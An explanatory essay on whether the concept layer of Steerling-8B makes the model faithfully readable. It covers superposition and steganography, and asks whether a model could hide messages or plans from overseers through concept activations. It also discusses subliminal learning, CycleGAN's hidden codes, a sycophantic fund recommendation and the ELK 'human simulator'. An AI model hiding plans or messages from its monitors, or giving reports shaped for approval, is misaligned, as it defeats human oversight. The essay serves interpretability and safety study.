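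Many of the pictures were artificial scenes of three to ten objects, some with added noise or blur. The researchers trained some probes to recover details of each scene from the model's hidden states, and others to recover them from only the highest logits for the first word of the answer. The table shows how often the probes were right for Qwen3-VL-8B, averaged so that each possible answer counts equally.

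| Detail of the image | Guessing | Top two logits | About 30–40 logits | Best hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of noise | 33% | 37% | 90% | 100% |
| Colour of the object in question | 12% | 14% | 84% | 85% |
| Shape of the object | 33% | 37% | 87% | 100% |
| Size of the object | 50% | 56% | 73% | 89% |

The top two logits, "Yes" and "No", mostly contained information about noise, which can properly affect the answer because it makes the picture harder to judge. Probes on these logits identified the type of noise about half the time in two of the models, but the signal was limited in Qwen. In all three models, the probes were barely better than guessing at the object's colour and shape.

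Probes given 30 to 40 logits recovered most of what the hidden states contained about the object's colour in Qwen and LLaVA, and somewhat less in Llama. They also recovered properties the question hadn't mentioned, such as the sphere's size when the question gave only its colour. Properties named in the question were easier to recover, so the logits did retain relevant information better.

More logits revealed more of the background. With several hundred logits, the probes' average error in estimating the number of other objects fell from 2.0 to less than 0.9. On ordinary photographs, when the question was about something else, probes using a similar number of logits were about 90% accurate at detecting whether a person was present. The top two logits gave no information about whether a person was present.

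People outside the company that runs the model can recover such details. Many commercial services show users the 20 highest logits for each reply. With only those logits, the probes still identified the object's colour between 36% and 56% of the time, depending on the model. They needed about 5,000 queries to approach their best performance, but did better than guessing with as few as 100.

None of these models had a concept layer. If a model with a concept layer and no residual produced the same logits, then by the data processing inequality its concepts would have to carry at least as much information about the sphere as the logits do. If no active concept were labelled as a colour, the information about the sphere's colour would have to be in the activations of other named concepts or of the unknown ones.

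The probes show that the information is available, not that the model uses it. These details can affect later words only through the cache or the written token, and a choice between "Yes" and "No" carries at most one bit.

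## Can harmless concepts add up to something none of them names?

Even if every concept carried only what its label describes, several together could have an effect that none of their labels describes. Each active concept adds its own direction to a single list of 4,096 numbers. The head receives only this list, and different combinations of concepts can produce similar sums.

### Many directions in few dimensions

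A flat sheet of paper has room for two perpendicular directions, and a space with 4,096 dimensions has room for 4,096. A network that gave every feature (a property of its input, such as "mentions a bird") its own perpendicular direction could therefore store no more features than it has dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small networks can store more by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular, a method called superposition. The number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

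One of their networks had to compress five features into two numbers and then recover all five. When the features were usually active, it kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, it kept all five, as arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

The drawback is that features can interfere with each other. Multiplying two arrows entry by entry and adding the results gives their inner product, which is zero if they are perpendicular. Otherwise, activity in one feature looks like some activity in the other. In a pentagon of arrows with length 1, neighbours have an inner product of 0.31, and arrows two places apart have one of −0.81. If only one feature is active, its neighbours seem active at 0.31, which is weak enough for the network to filter out.

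Now suppose both neighbours of feature A are active and A is not. Their arrows partly cancel, and the sum points exactly along A, with a length of 0.62. The network reads A at 0.62 and each of the two active features at only 0.19. No later step can correct this, because A alone, active at 0.62, would have produced the same two stored numbers.

Such accidents are rare in the data the network trained on. If each feature is absent 90% of the time, independently of the others, a given pair is active together only 1% of the time. But someone who looks for them can find them. Elhage and colleagues searched for the small input changes that would do the most damage, and found that their networks were more than three times as vulnerable to such changes once superposition had formed.

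Two directions tend to interfere less with each other in spaces with more dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions of length 1 typically have an inner product of about 0.016, and the closest pair among 33,732 such directions would reach only about 0.1. Learned directions are probably less evenly spread, since related concepts such as mortgages and interest rates may have similar directions.

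### What a sum of labelled directions can reach

Steerling-8B has 33,732 known concepts in a space of 4,096 dimensions. If 4,096 of their directions are independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, then every direction in the hidden state is a weighted sum of those 4,096. Even a direction that stood for "hide this from the user" would equal some mixture of the directions for cooking, tax law and thousands of other labelled topics.

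This is less alarming than it sounds, because it would also be true of 4,096 random directions, and the mixture may need thousands of concepts with weights of any size, positive or negative. The module limits every activation to between 0 and 1 and allows only 32 known concepts to be active at a position.

The ban on negative weights may not exclude much. With eight times as many directions as dimensions, random directions would be spread widely enough that positive weights alone could combine them to reach any direction. Learned directions, however, might all lean one way and leave some directions out of reach. The cap at 1 limits how much each concept can contribute to the sum, although training can compensate by lengthening the concept's embedding.

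The limit of 32 is much more restrictive. If the directions were random, even a well-chosen set of 32 would have a sum about 70 degrees from a typical target (90 degrees would mean no resemblance). The known concepts can therefore closely approximate only a small share of all directions.

But a poor approximation can still change a word, because the head only compares scores. Suppose that directions are random and each concept adds 1 point to the score of its own token. For any other token, the 32 concepts that raise its score most would add about 0.05 points each, or 1.7 in total. Those concepts' own tokens would each score about 1.1, so the other token would win.

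This rough calculation leaves out the unknown concepts and the residual. It also assumes that somebody picks the 32 concepts from the entire library for this purpose. In ordinary text, the active concepts mostly belong to a few related topics.

### An exact account of an unnamed result

In a smaller, hypothetical example, the concepts gardening, shipping and opera add 3.0 to the logits of "soil", "cargo" and "aria" respectively. Each concept also adds 1.2 to the logit of an unrelated token, "password".

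| Active concepts | "soil" | "cargo" | "aria" | "password" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gardening | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Gardening and shipping | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Gardening, shipping and opera | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.6 |

With all three active, "password" has the highest score. If these were the only tokens, it would have a probability of 38%, and the others would have 21% each.

Every attribution is exact. The auditor sees that gardening, shipping and opera each contributed 1.2 to the score for "password", for a total of 3.6. Removing any one of the three concepts confirms this, because the score falls to 2.4 and is no longer the highest. The labels may also describe the text accurately, but none of them explains why the model wrote "password".

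Checking each concept in advance would probably miss the problem. Guide Labs' alignment metric compares a concept's name with the tokens its embedding boosts most, and "password" could rank hundreds of places down in all three lists. Checking combinations is much harder, because 33,732 concepts form about 6.4 trillion sets of three.

A result that no single concept names can be harmless. Concepts for France and for capital cities could together favour "Paris", and a useful model should combine them in this way. A similar combination at the lending office could be more troubling. Suppose its form has boxes for renting a home, having moved recently and working part-time, and the cashier deducts a few points for each one ticked. No box mentions age, but the office will turn away more young people. Someone would notice this only by looking at the combined effect of the deductions.

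Such a combination, like anything else in the last layer, could influence later steps only through the token the model writes, and only if something could decode it.

### Side effects of a real concept

Guide Labs has published a real example of a concept direction that affects unrelated tokens. The concept is academic and commercial publishing, and its effect on each token is the inner product of its direction with that token's row in the head. The tokens it raises most include "ISBN", "Publisher", "Penguin" and "engage". "Engage" is probably on the list because it ends "Cengage", the name of a publisher.

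The same direction has a negative effect on "problem", "breakpoints" and several fragments of code. Subtracting the concept, which should only suppress text about publishing, therefore raises these tokens. Guide Labs reports that they can then dominate the generated text. Its remedy is to subtract only the positive effects:

new logit = old logit − s × max(0, effect of the concept on the token)

Here s is the strength of the suppression. If s is 1 and the concept's effect on "ISBN" is 3, the logit of "ISBN" falls by 3. If its effect on "problem" is −2, the logit of "problem" stays the same instead of rising by 2.

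This remedy applies only when somebody suppresses a concept. It would not affect "password" in the three-concept example, where the unwanted effects are positive and nobody is editing the model. Guide Labs also combines the remedy with a negative push on hidden states in earlier layers, and the formula does not filter the side effects of that push.

The publishing case shows that a concept direction can have large effects on tokens its label would not suggest. It is a single example that Guide Labs chose to illustrate negative effects, so it doesn't show how often small positive effects add up to a winning token. The company acknowledges that a direction may also favour unrelated tokens such as filler words, and it had the model practise on injected concepts during mid-training partly to fix this. Anyone with the model's weights could look for cases where small positive effects add up by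 collecting predictions in which the winning token ranks low for every concept that contributed to it.

### Does the concept module avoid superposition?

The technical report claims that the concept module "sidesteps superposition by construction", because each concept has its own learned embedding. In an ordinary model, researchers have to search for the directions that features use, and may find the wrong ones. In Steerling-8B, the concept directions are parameters that anyone can look up. This is an advantage because, even when a sum is ambiguous, the list of activations shows which concepts went into it. In the pentagon, the list would include the two neighbours of A but not A itself.

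But giving each concept its own embedding doesn't stop the embeddings from overlapping. Elhage and colleagues say that directions are in superposition if the matrix of their inner products has no inverse, which always happens when there are more directions than dimensions. By this definition, the module uses superposition heavily, with about eight known concepts per dimension. Its 101,196 unknown concepts share at most 256 dimensions, or at least 395 per dimension.

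Elhage and colleagues use a related measure of how much one concept's direction overlaps with all the others: the sum of its squared inner products with them. A total of 1 or more means that some group of other features can activate the direction as strongly as its own feature does. In the pentagon, the total is 1.5. For 33,732 directions of length 1 in 4,096 dimensions, the average total must be at least 7.2, however training arranges them. A group that activates a direction this strongly may include many concepts, so the limit of 32 offers some protection.

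Overlap can also affect which concepts appear on the list. The networks that compute the activations derive 33,732 values from the 4,096 numbers in the hidden state, so a mixture of other features in that state could activate a concept that is not in the text.

The company's claim is reasonable if it means that nobody has to search for the module's directions. It could not hold for the 32 transformer layers before the module. Nothing in their architecture assigns a direction to each feature, and the hidden states that pass between those layers have the same 4,096 dimensions as an ordinary model's.

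### Computing with more features than neurons

Networks can both store features in superposition and compute on them in that form. Superposition would matter less if a network had to separate features before using them.

Elhage and colleagues trained networks to compute a simple function, the absolute value, for several features. Each neuron in these networks adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Computing the absolute value of one number normally takes two such neurons, one for positive inputs and one for negative inputs. The trained networks used neurons that served more than one feature.

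Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) proved a more general result in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*. In their main task, a network has to determine whether both features in each possible pair are active. The obvious solution uses one neuron per pair, which takes 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features.

Their solution connects each neuron to a random subset of the features. The neuron counts how many of them are active and subtracts 1, so it responds only if at least two are active. Suppose 50 neurons are connected to both "Texas" and "capital". The network tests for this pair by averaging their outputs. If only "Texas" and "capital" are active, each neuron outputs 1, and so the average is 1. If "capital" and "robin" are active instead, a neuron responds only if it is also connected to "robin". If one of the 50 is, the average is 0.02, which is easy to tell apart from 1.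 Each neuron is used to test for many pairs, and averaging keeps the pairs distinguishable as long as few features are active at once.

Small errors could still build up over many layers. Hänni and colleagues therefore designed layers that correct them, so that a network with d neurons per layer can imitate a deep circuit with about d^1.5 features per layer. For d = 4,096, that is roughly 262,000 features, ignoring logarithmic factors. They also proved that a weighted sum can extract the answer for any pair from a wide enough layer with random weights, so a network may not need finely tuned weights to compute in this way.

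Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved that for a broad class of tasks, including this one, n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features. For 4,096 neurons, that is about 1.4 million, though the proof omits constant factors that could change the figure considerably. A network can store exponentially many features, so computing features is much more demanding than storing them. The paper also gives an error-free construction that comes close to the limit, but the network it requires grows steeply with the number of features active at once. For v active features, its size includes a factor of v × 2^v, which is 10,240 when v is ten.

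### Do trained networks compute this way?

These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Researchers have debated whether it does, using a small test that Braun and colleagues introduced in 2025. A network with 50 neurons has to compute 100 functions, each of which returns its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The simple strategy is to get 50 functions right and ignore the rest, but the trained network did better.

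Bhagat and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced this advantage to an accident in the setup. The correct answers for each function contained small amounts of the other inputs, and the network did better by reproducing this mixture. They found that the advantage grew with the amount of mixing and vanished without it.

In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then changed how training penalised errors. With the usual squared errors, the network used the simple strategy. Raising errors to the fourth power penalised completely ignoring a function much more heavily, and the network learned all 100 functions about equally well. Other exponents above 2 gave similar results. This is good evidence that training can produce computation in superposition, but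 the result depends on a penalty not normally used to train language models.

Trained networks may also compute differently from the theoretical constructions. In *Compressed Computation* (2025), Newgas trained a small network on the task with pairs of features, and it learned dense circuits instead of the sparse ones in the proofs. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) warns that several mechanisms are consistent with a layer having fewer neurons than features, so the counts alone don't prove that the layer computes in superposition.

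For large language models, the evidence is less direct. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) reports that experiments that disturb hidden states have found signs of error correction for specific features. Deep computation in superposition would need such a mechanism, but finding one does not show what a model computes with it.

### Unnamed features in the unread layers

If the layers before the concept module compute in superposition, an intermediate step such as "capital of Texas" may have no neuron of its own and exist only as a pattern across many neurons that are also used for unrelated pairs of concepts. Someone who inspected those neurons one at a time would see a mix of harmless topics.

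The concept library is also unlikely to have a name for every such step. Adler and Shavit cite researchers who identified about twelve million interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet and thought the true number was probably orders of magnitude higher. Steerling-8B has 134,928 concepts, and three quarters of them have no label from training. The two models differ in size and design, so the comparison is only a rough guide to how much the concepts might leave out.

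Rare features may be the hardest to find. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that common and important features tend to receive cleaner directions, while packing rare ones together does less harm. A feature that matters only in unusual situations, such as one for recognizing a chance to deceive someone, could therefore be among those that overlap most with others.

These features are still readable in principle despite superposition, because only a few need to be active at once and each still has a direction. For example, the "Texas" features that Lindsey and colleagues edited were in layers that had no labels. But the researchers had to search those layers directly, and for most prompts they found no satisfying explanation.

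## Could a model pass itself a hidden message through the concept layer?

Combinations of harmless concepts would be more worrying if they worked as messages. For example, a model might activate a few unrelated topics at one token as a reminder to follow some plan later. Steganography is the practice of hiding a message in ordinary-looking content. Its theory comes from cryptography and shows what a hidden message needs to work.

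### Two prisoners and a warden

In 1983, Gustavus Simmons described the problem through a story about two prisoners, which *Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, von Ahn and Langford, 2009) retells. Alice and Bob want to plan an escape, but a warden reads every letter they exchange. If he finds a code or anything encrypted, he puts them both in solitary confinement. Encryption alone can't help them, because it hides a message's contents but not its existence.

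Suppose they agree that ending a letter with "Yours" means 0 and ending it with "Best wishes" means 1. If Alice normally uses each phrase half the time, and her secret bits are also half 0s and half 1s, her letters look the same with or without a message. But if she normally writes "Yours" 90% of the time, sending one bit per letter would raise "Best wishes" from 10% to 50%, and the warden might notice.

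Christian Cachin proposed a measure of this risk in 1998. As *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) explains, it compares the probabilities of ordinary letters, C, with those of letters that contain hidden messages, S. The measure is their relative entropy, added up over every possible letter x:

D(C‖S) = sum of C(x) × log₂ [C(x) / S(x)]

A hiding method is perfectly secure if this number is zero. In the example, it is

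0.9 × log₂ (0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × log₂ (0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits per letter

If Alice is writing innocently, ten letters give the warden an average of 5.3 bits of evidence that she is, which corresponds to odds of about 40 to 1. He can therefore soon tell innocent letters from coded ones.

Alice can avoid detection by hiding less in each letter. Her usual choice between the two phrases has an entropy of 0.47 bits. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) describes a method that can hide almost this much per letter without changing how often she uses each phrase, if she spreads her message over many letters.

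### Messages that no efficient observer can detect

Cachin's measure allows for a warden with unlimited computing power. Hopper and colleagues asked what a warden with realistic computing power could detect. Their warden knows how Alice normally writes and which hiding method she might be using, and he even chooses the secret messages. He then receives letters and has to say whether they contain those messages. His advantage is

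| P(he says "hidden" when there is a message) − P(he says "hidden" when there is none) |

The method is secure if this advantage is negligible for every efficient warden.

Their simplest method hides one bit. Alice and Bob share a secret key that assigns a 0 or a 1 to every possible letter, in a pattern that looks random to anyone without the key. To send a 1, Alice writes an ordinary letter and checks its value. If it is 1, she sends the letter. Otherwise, she writes another and sends it, whatever its value. Bob receives the right bit about three quarters of the time, so Alice repeats the bit in several letters and Bob takes the majority value. The warden sees only letters that Alice might have written anyway, at their usual frequencies.

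Hopper and colleagues proved that two conditions are necessary and sufficient for secure steganography of this kind. The sender must be able to produce samples of ordinary communication, and one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, must exist. Most cryptographers believe they do. But the sender needs about a million drafts to hide 20 bits in a single block of text, and no method that works for every kind of communication can do much better.

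### Could the concept layer carry such a message?

The theory suggests that a hidden message requires a sender with some room to vary the content, a receiver, a way of decoding the message that both share, and some benefit to the sender from sending it. Here the sender would be the upstream layers, and the content would be the vector of concept activations at one position.

A hidden message needs some freedom in what the sender writes, and that freedom is easy to find. Simmons showed in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* that it can come from bits that serve another purpose. If some bits of a message prove who sent it, the sender can use part of them for a secret, which weakens the proof. In Steerling-8B, the choice of known concepts alone could carry up to 364 bits. Because of the residual, training could also change how the module computes its activations without changing any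 logits. The main pressure on the known activations is the penalty for disagreeing with the labels.

To detect a hidden message in these activations, a developer would need to know what activations without one look like. The warden can compare Alice's letters with those of other prisoners, but a developer may have no copy of the model that is known not to hide messages.

The two sides must also share a way of decoding, but they don't always need a secret key. *Public-Key Steganography* (von Ahn and Hopper) showed that, under certain computational assumptions, people who have never exchanged a secret can hide messages from an efficient observer. In a neural network, training could supply the code by adjusting the sending and receiving parts together. But the developers have the weights, so they also have any key stored in them. The proofs of secrecy assume a warden who sees only the letters,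 so they don't show that a model could hide a message from someone who can inspect all its computations. Finding the decoding rule among eight billion parameters could still be very difficult.

The requirement for a receiver is where the standard design fails. As Guide Labs describes it, the module passes its output only to the language-model head, and later positions use only the written tokens and the key-value cache. In terms of mutual information,

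I(later computation; concept vector | cache, written tokens) = 0

Once the cache and the written tokens are known, the concept vector adds no information about what the model will compute next. In the lending office, the cashier shreds each form after paying out or refusing, so the officer can't use a coded note on the form as a reminder.

A plan stored in the concept vector could therefore reach later computation only by changing which token the model writes. That token carries at most 17 bits, and anyone can read it. To stay hidden, the plan would also have to be disguised in the text, and a model that can do that would not need the concept layer. In evaluations, language models have shown a limited but growing ability to hide short messages in ordinary-looking text.

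In the standard design, ordinary training on text also can't teach a model to pass information to later tokens through its concept vectors. Training signals from later tokens reach the layers that produced the earlier keys and values, but not the concept vectors above those layers. Reinforcement learning could strengthen a pattern of concepts that led to a useful token, but only because it led to that token.

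The model also doesn't need to hide messages in the concept layer. It can already pass a plan for "rabbit" through the cache without disguising it, because nobody checks the cache for named concepts.

The receivers discussed so far are inside the model, but a developer could add one outside it. Suppose a company records Steerling-8B's concept activations and uses a second copy of the model to check them for warning signs. That copy would receive the activations and have the same weights as the sender. If the company then trained both copies together and rewarded them when the check raised no alarm, training would also give them an incentive to develop a code.

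### Designs that return concepts to the model

In some designs, later layers do receive the concepts. *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts* (Tack, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) describes one such design, Meta's CoCoMix. A sparse autoencoder breaks down the hidden states of GPT-2, a small existing model, into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers select as concepts the features that most affect GPT-2's prediction of the next token, then train a new model to predict those concepts partway through its layers.

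The new model compresses its strongest concept predictions into a single vector and inserts it after the hidden state of the current token:

h₁, c₁, h₂, c₂, h₃, c₃ …

Here h₁ is the hidden state at the first token and c₁ is the concept vector inserted after it. The remaining layers process the whole sequence, so they can use c₁ when they work on the third token. A model with 1.38 billion parameters matched ordinary training with 21.5% fewer tokens, so the insertion appears to help. Researchers can also change the predicted concepts to steer what the model writes.

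CoCoMix therefore meets the requirement for a receiver. It also trains everything together, so errors in predicting tokens can change both the concept predictions and the layers that use them. The strengths of the predicted concepts could come to carry information that their descriptions omit. But the ordinary hidden states travel alongside the concept vectors, and the cache still works as usual. Both can carry information that doesn't fit the concepts, so there is little pressure to disguise it.

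The pressure would be much greater in a 32-layer model that returned only named concepts to its first layer, with no residual, because any hidden chain of reasoning longer than 32 steps would have to pass through those concepts. Suppose the model needs to carry the number 47 into its next pass and has no concept for it. It could learn to set "gardening" to 0.47 whenever gardening doesn't matter. The next pass would receive this value, and training would reinforce both setting and reading it.

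| Design | What receives the concepts | Other routes for the same information | Pressure to hide it in concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept module before the head | The head | Key-value cache | Little or none |
| CoCoMix | Later layers, including at later tokens | Hidden states and key-value cache | Little |
| Loop that returns only named concepts | The first layer on the next pass | Key-value cache, for up to 32 steps | Strong for longer reasoning |
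| Concept activations used to train another model | The other model's weights | Any other training data | Depends on what the training rewards |

A stricter design that forces all long reasoning through readable concepts makes those concepts more important to read, but it also makes the model more likely to use them in ways that no longer match their names.

### A code that two networks developed in training

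A pair of image networks shows this effect. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (2017), Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler trained one network to turn aerial photographs into maps and another to turn the maps back into photographs. They used about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps. Training rewarded the first network for maps that looked real, and both networks for reproducing the original photograph.

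The first network encoded details of the photograph in the map, using variations of colour too faint for people to see. Without them, the second network would have had to guess most of what the photograph showed. In one case, it exactly restored a pattern of black dots on a white roof, even though the roof looked solid grey on the map.

Chu and colleagues tested the code by adding random noise to the map. Noise of only about 1% of the brightness range changed the restored photograph almost as much as far stronger noise did. Saving the map as a compressed JPEG destroyed the reconstruction. They also edited a tree into a field at two different places and measured how each edit changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, the second network produced a photograph with both trees. The code could therefore combine separate pieces of information by addition, as a concept layer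 does.

This system met all four requirements. The map's faint colours had room to vary, the two networks learned the code together, the second network received it, and training rewarded accurate photographs. Neither network had to intend to deceive anyone. The second network became more sensitive to faint changes as training went on, so a smaller signal was enough.

Chu and colleagues suggest adding an extra channel to the map, so that the first network could store the details there instead of hiding them in the visible image. In a concept layer, unknown concepts or a residual could serve the same purpose. They might make the model less likely to encode extra information in the named concepts, but they would also let it pass on information that nobody can read. Mahinpei and colleagues added an unlabelled neuron and found that the labelled ones could still carry extra information, so even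 the benefit isn't guaranteed.

The opposite approach is to disrupt the code. Chu and colleagues suggest that preventing the networks from hiding information might force them to learn more meaningful links between photographs and maps. In a loop of named concepts, rounding each activation to yes or no would stop the model from storing 47 as 0.47, but the model could still encode a message in its choice of which concepts to activate.

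### When one model's outputs train another

A model's outputs can also reach a receiver by becoming training data. In distillation, developers train a student model to reproduce a teacher model's logits, which contain much more information than the teacher's written tokens. Steerling-8B has far more logits than numbers in its hidden state, so a student that received all the logits at full precision could normally work out nearly the entire hidden state.

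Even a small share of the logits can contain unexpected details. When Fedzechkina and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-8B whether an object was in a picture, their probes could also estimate where it was. With nine possible locations, guessing would be right 11% of the time. A probe on roughly 500 logits was right 35% of the time, compared with 37% for one on the best hidden state. The researchers trained their probes to find the location, so this doesn't show that a student model would learn it.

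In other experiments, a student model did learn something that nobody put into its training data on purpose. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated and extended the experiments in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), mainly with Qwen2.5-7B.

They told a teacher model that it loved wolves and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers in the right format and trained a student model on 10,000 of the rest. The student never saw the instruction about wolves. Before training, the word "wolf" appeared in 8.9% of the student's answers to questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" After training, it appeared in 50.4% of answers in one setup and 97.9% in another.

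The teacher and the student began as the same model, which seems to matter because Cloud and colleagues did not observe the effect when the two had different base models. A hypothesis that Nief and colleagues attribute to Amir Zur and colleagues may explain why. Raising the score of "owl" also raises the scores of unrelated tokens, such as "087", through the same kind of overlap that let gardening, shipping and opera favour "password". If a teacher that favours owls writes "087" slightly more often, learning to write "087" may also make a student favour "owl", but only if the student has the same accidental link.

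Nief and colleagues also found that the effect was fragile. They trained the student with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small addition to them. The addition's rank limits how complex it can be. The share of answers that mentioned wolves depended strongly on this rank and on the system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of each conversation.

| Prompt in training | Prompt in testing | Rank | Answers with "wolf" |
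|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Qwen prompt | Same | 2 | 1.0% |
| Standard Qwen prompt | Same | 32 | 50.4% |
| Standard Qwen prompt | Same | 512 | 10.3% |
| Standard Qwen prompt | None | 32 | 12.9% |
| Prompt naming ChatGPT | Same | 8 | 97.9% |

The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights instead of a small addition to them, and they found almost none in Llama 3.1. They conclude that subliminal learning is a by-product of LoRA and an unstable way to transmit behaviour. This fits their experiments well but may not cover every case. Cloud and colleagues found strong and consistent effects when they trained models through OpenAI's commercial service, whose training method is not public. Nief and colleagues also mention later work by George Morgulis and John Hewitt, who transmitted traits more consistently by steering the teacher with a trained vector instead of a prompt.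 Steerling-8B's concepts can also serve as steering directions, so this variant may be more relevant to concept models.

The researchers also located the learned preference inside the student. With the standard prompt, switching on the LoRA addition only at the word "Qwen" recovered most of the effect. The effect was concentrated in the feed-forward parts of the first half of the layers. They then copied the outputs of these parts into an untrained model with a different prompt. This reproduced the preference at many positions, but not at the last token before the answer, which suggests that attention has to process the signal first. A concept layer before the head might show "wolves" when the student names its favourite animal, but the change that produced this answer would be in much earlier layers.

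Subliminal learning differs from sending a message on purpose. The teacher did not need to choose its numbers with the aim of influencing a student, and these experiments do not show that it could use them to send an arbitrary instruction, such as "wait until Friday". The student came to prefer wolves because training on the numbers changed its weights, not because it decoded a statement about wolves. The image networks are an intermediate case, because they could encode the details of almost any photograph but had no intention to hide anything.

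These differences affect which precautions would help if developers trained one model on another's concept activations. Removing examples with suspicious concepts might not prevent a trait from spreading, just as removing everything except numbers did not stop the preference for wolves from spreading. Choosing a student with a different base model might prevent it, but would be less effective against a deliberate code, because a different model could still learn to read the code if its training rewarded that.

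## Does training a layer to be readable make it truthful?

Training determines both whether a concept's activation can be decoded and what that activation means. For Steerling-8B's known concepts, much of that meaning comes from the concept loss, which penalizes activations that disagree with the labels on the training text. A low concept loss shows that the activations match the labels, but not how the model produces that match or whether it uses a concept the way a person would.

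### What the concept loss rewards

Each label applies to a whole passage, usually around 150 tokens of ordinary text or 256 of code or mathematics. It doesn't specify which words express the concept. Guide Labs therefore combines a concept's activations at all the tokens into one score for the passage:

passage score = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)(1 − a₃) …

Here a₁ is the concept's activation at the first token. The loss is small if the score is close to 1 for a passage with the label and close to 0 for a passage without it.

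Suppose the passage "Alice likes ice cream" is labelled "dessert". If the concept's activation is 0.9 at one word and 0.1 at the other three, the score is 0.93, whether the 0.9 is at "cream" or at "Alice". In a passage of 150 tokens, an activation of only 0.02 at every token gives a score of 0.95. The concept loss therefore does not favour activating the concept at the relevant words, although predicting words well may.

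The labels are also imperfect. They come from an annotator that Guide Labs built on a model with 0.6 billion parameters. A language model rated 4.93 million of the annotator's labels on new passages, and the average was 2.94 out of 5, where 2 means that the concept is at least minimally present. The annotator also assigns only a limited number of concepts to each passage, so it can omit some that are present. The concept loss treats every missing label as an absence, so it penalises a model for correctly activating an omitted concept.

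Guide Labs measures concept loss on held-out text with labels from the same annotator. A model that reproduces the annotator's mistakes will therefore score better than one that corrects them.

Even perfect labels would describe the passage and not the model's reasons for writing it. If a model recommends a fund because the user seems to want encouragement, the text is still about investing, so activating "Investing and Capital Markets" would match the label.

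### What the model knows and what people expect

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains this problem through an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system's predictor takes a proposed series of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. The system then chooses actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these actions might let a thief take the diamond and make the camera show a fake one.

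To predict that video correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its computation. The developers therefore add a second output, called a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on scenes simple enough for people to know the right answer.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that could result. A direct translator converts the predictor's knowledge into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the direct translator finds the diamond's location and answers "no" if the thief has it. A human simulator uses only the proposed actions and the predicted video to work out what a person would believe after seeing them. If the fake is convincing, it answers "yes".

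Both reporters answer every training question correctly, so they have the same loss. Christiano and colleagues argue that this training does not rule out the human simulator, not that it will necessarily produce it. If the people who provide the answers sometimes make mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

A concept layer is in a similar position to the reporter, with the annotator in place of the people. An eight-billion-parameter model should easily learn what a much smaller annotator would say about a passage. In the lending office, a supervisor might grade the officer's forms against how she would have filled them in. The officer could get perfect grades by learning her habits, whatever the private notes contain.

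For most of Steerling-8B's concepts, the difference between what the model represents internally and what a reader would expect it to report probably matters little. Nearly all of these concepts are topics, and anyone reading a passage can tell that it is about baseball or tax law, so the two usually match.

An accurate report can differ from the one people expect when the relevant fact is not visible in the text. Suppose the library had a concept for misleading medical advice, and a training passage gave a wrong dosage that the annotator missed. A model that had learned the right dosage would get a lower concept loss by keeping this concept inactive, so training would penalise the accurate report and reward the expected one.

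One proposal for the vault problem is to reward a reporter if its answers respond to changes in the predictor's internal state, since a human simulator looks only at the actions and the video. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which a reporter could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a viewer would consider possible. Its answers would then vary with the predictor's state without describing it. A concept layer's activations, too, have to depend on the hidden state in the way their names suggest, and showing that they depend on it in some way is not enough.

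Another remedy is to make the predictor rely on the reporter's answers. A human simulator would leave out the tampering, so the predictions would get worse and training would favour more informative answers. A strict concept bottleneck creates a similar incentive. Steerling-8B's residual largely removes that incentive, because it gives the head whatever the concepts leave out. Even without a residual, the concept activations could leak the missing information to the head while the concepts' names stayed wrong.

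### Could the named concepts do no work?

After Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a forum poster raised a related objection to training the model's concept activations to match labels, calling it an obvious example of "The Most Forbidden Technique". This means training a model on the output of the tool that people use to inspect it. Such training may change what the tool shows without changing the behaviour the tool was meant to reveal. The poster suspected that Steerling-8B could look interpretable even if the concepts it lists have no causal effect on its decisions.

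The technical report on Steerling-8B partly answers this question. Guide Labs uses "causal faithfulness" to mean a correct account of a variable's effect, and "semantic faithfulness" to mean a correct account of what the variable stands for. Steerling-8B's concepts lie on the path to the output, so editing one changes the logits by a predictable amount.

This remains true if a variable's name is wrong. Suppose the variable called "Risk and Danger" really responds to numbered lists. A reader would misunderstand what it represents, but it would still add its calculated amount to the logit of "risky", and removing it would still lower that logit.

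This answer is weaker for the unedited model, because the residual would make up for any difference in the concepts and the model would write the same word. Editing a concept can affect the output, so the poster was wrong if they meant to deny that. They had a better case if they meant that the model may not need its named concepts to make a decision.

The comparison with training against a monitor is also only partly right. The concept loss trains the readout directly, but it rewards descriptions of the text and doesn't penalise particular thoughts. It therefore creates no special incentive for the model to hide a plan, but also no incentive to reveal one that the text doesn't show.

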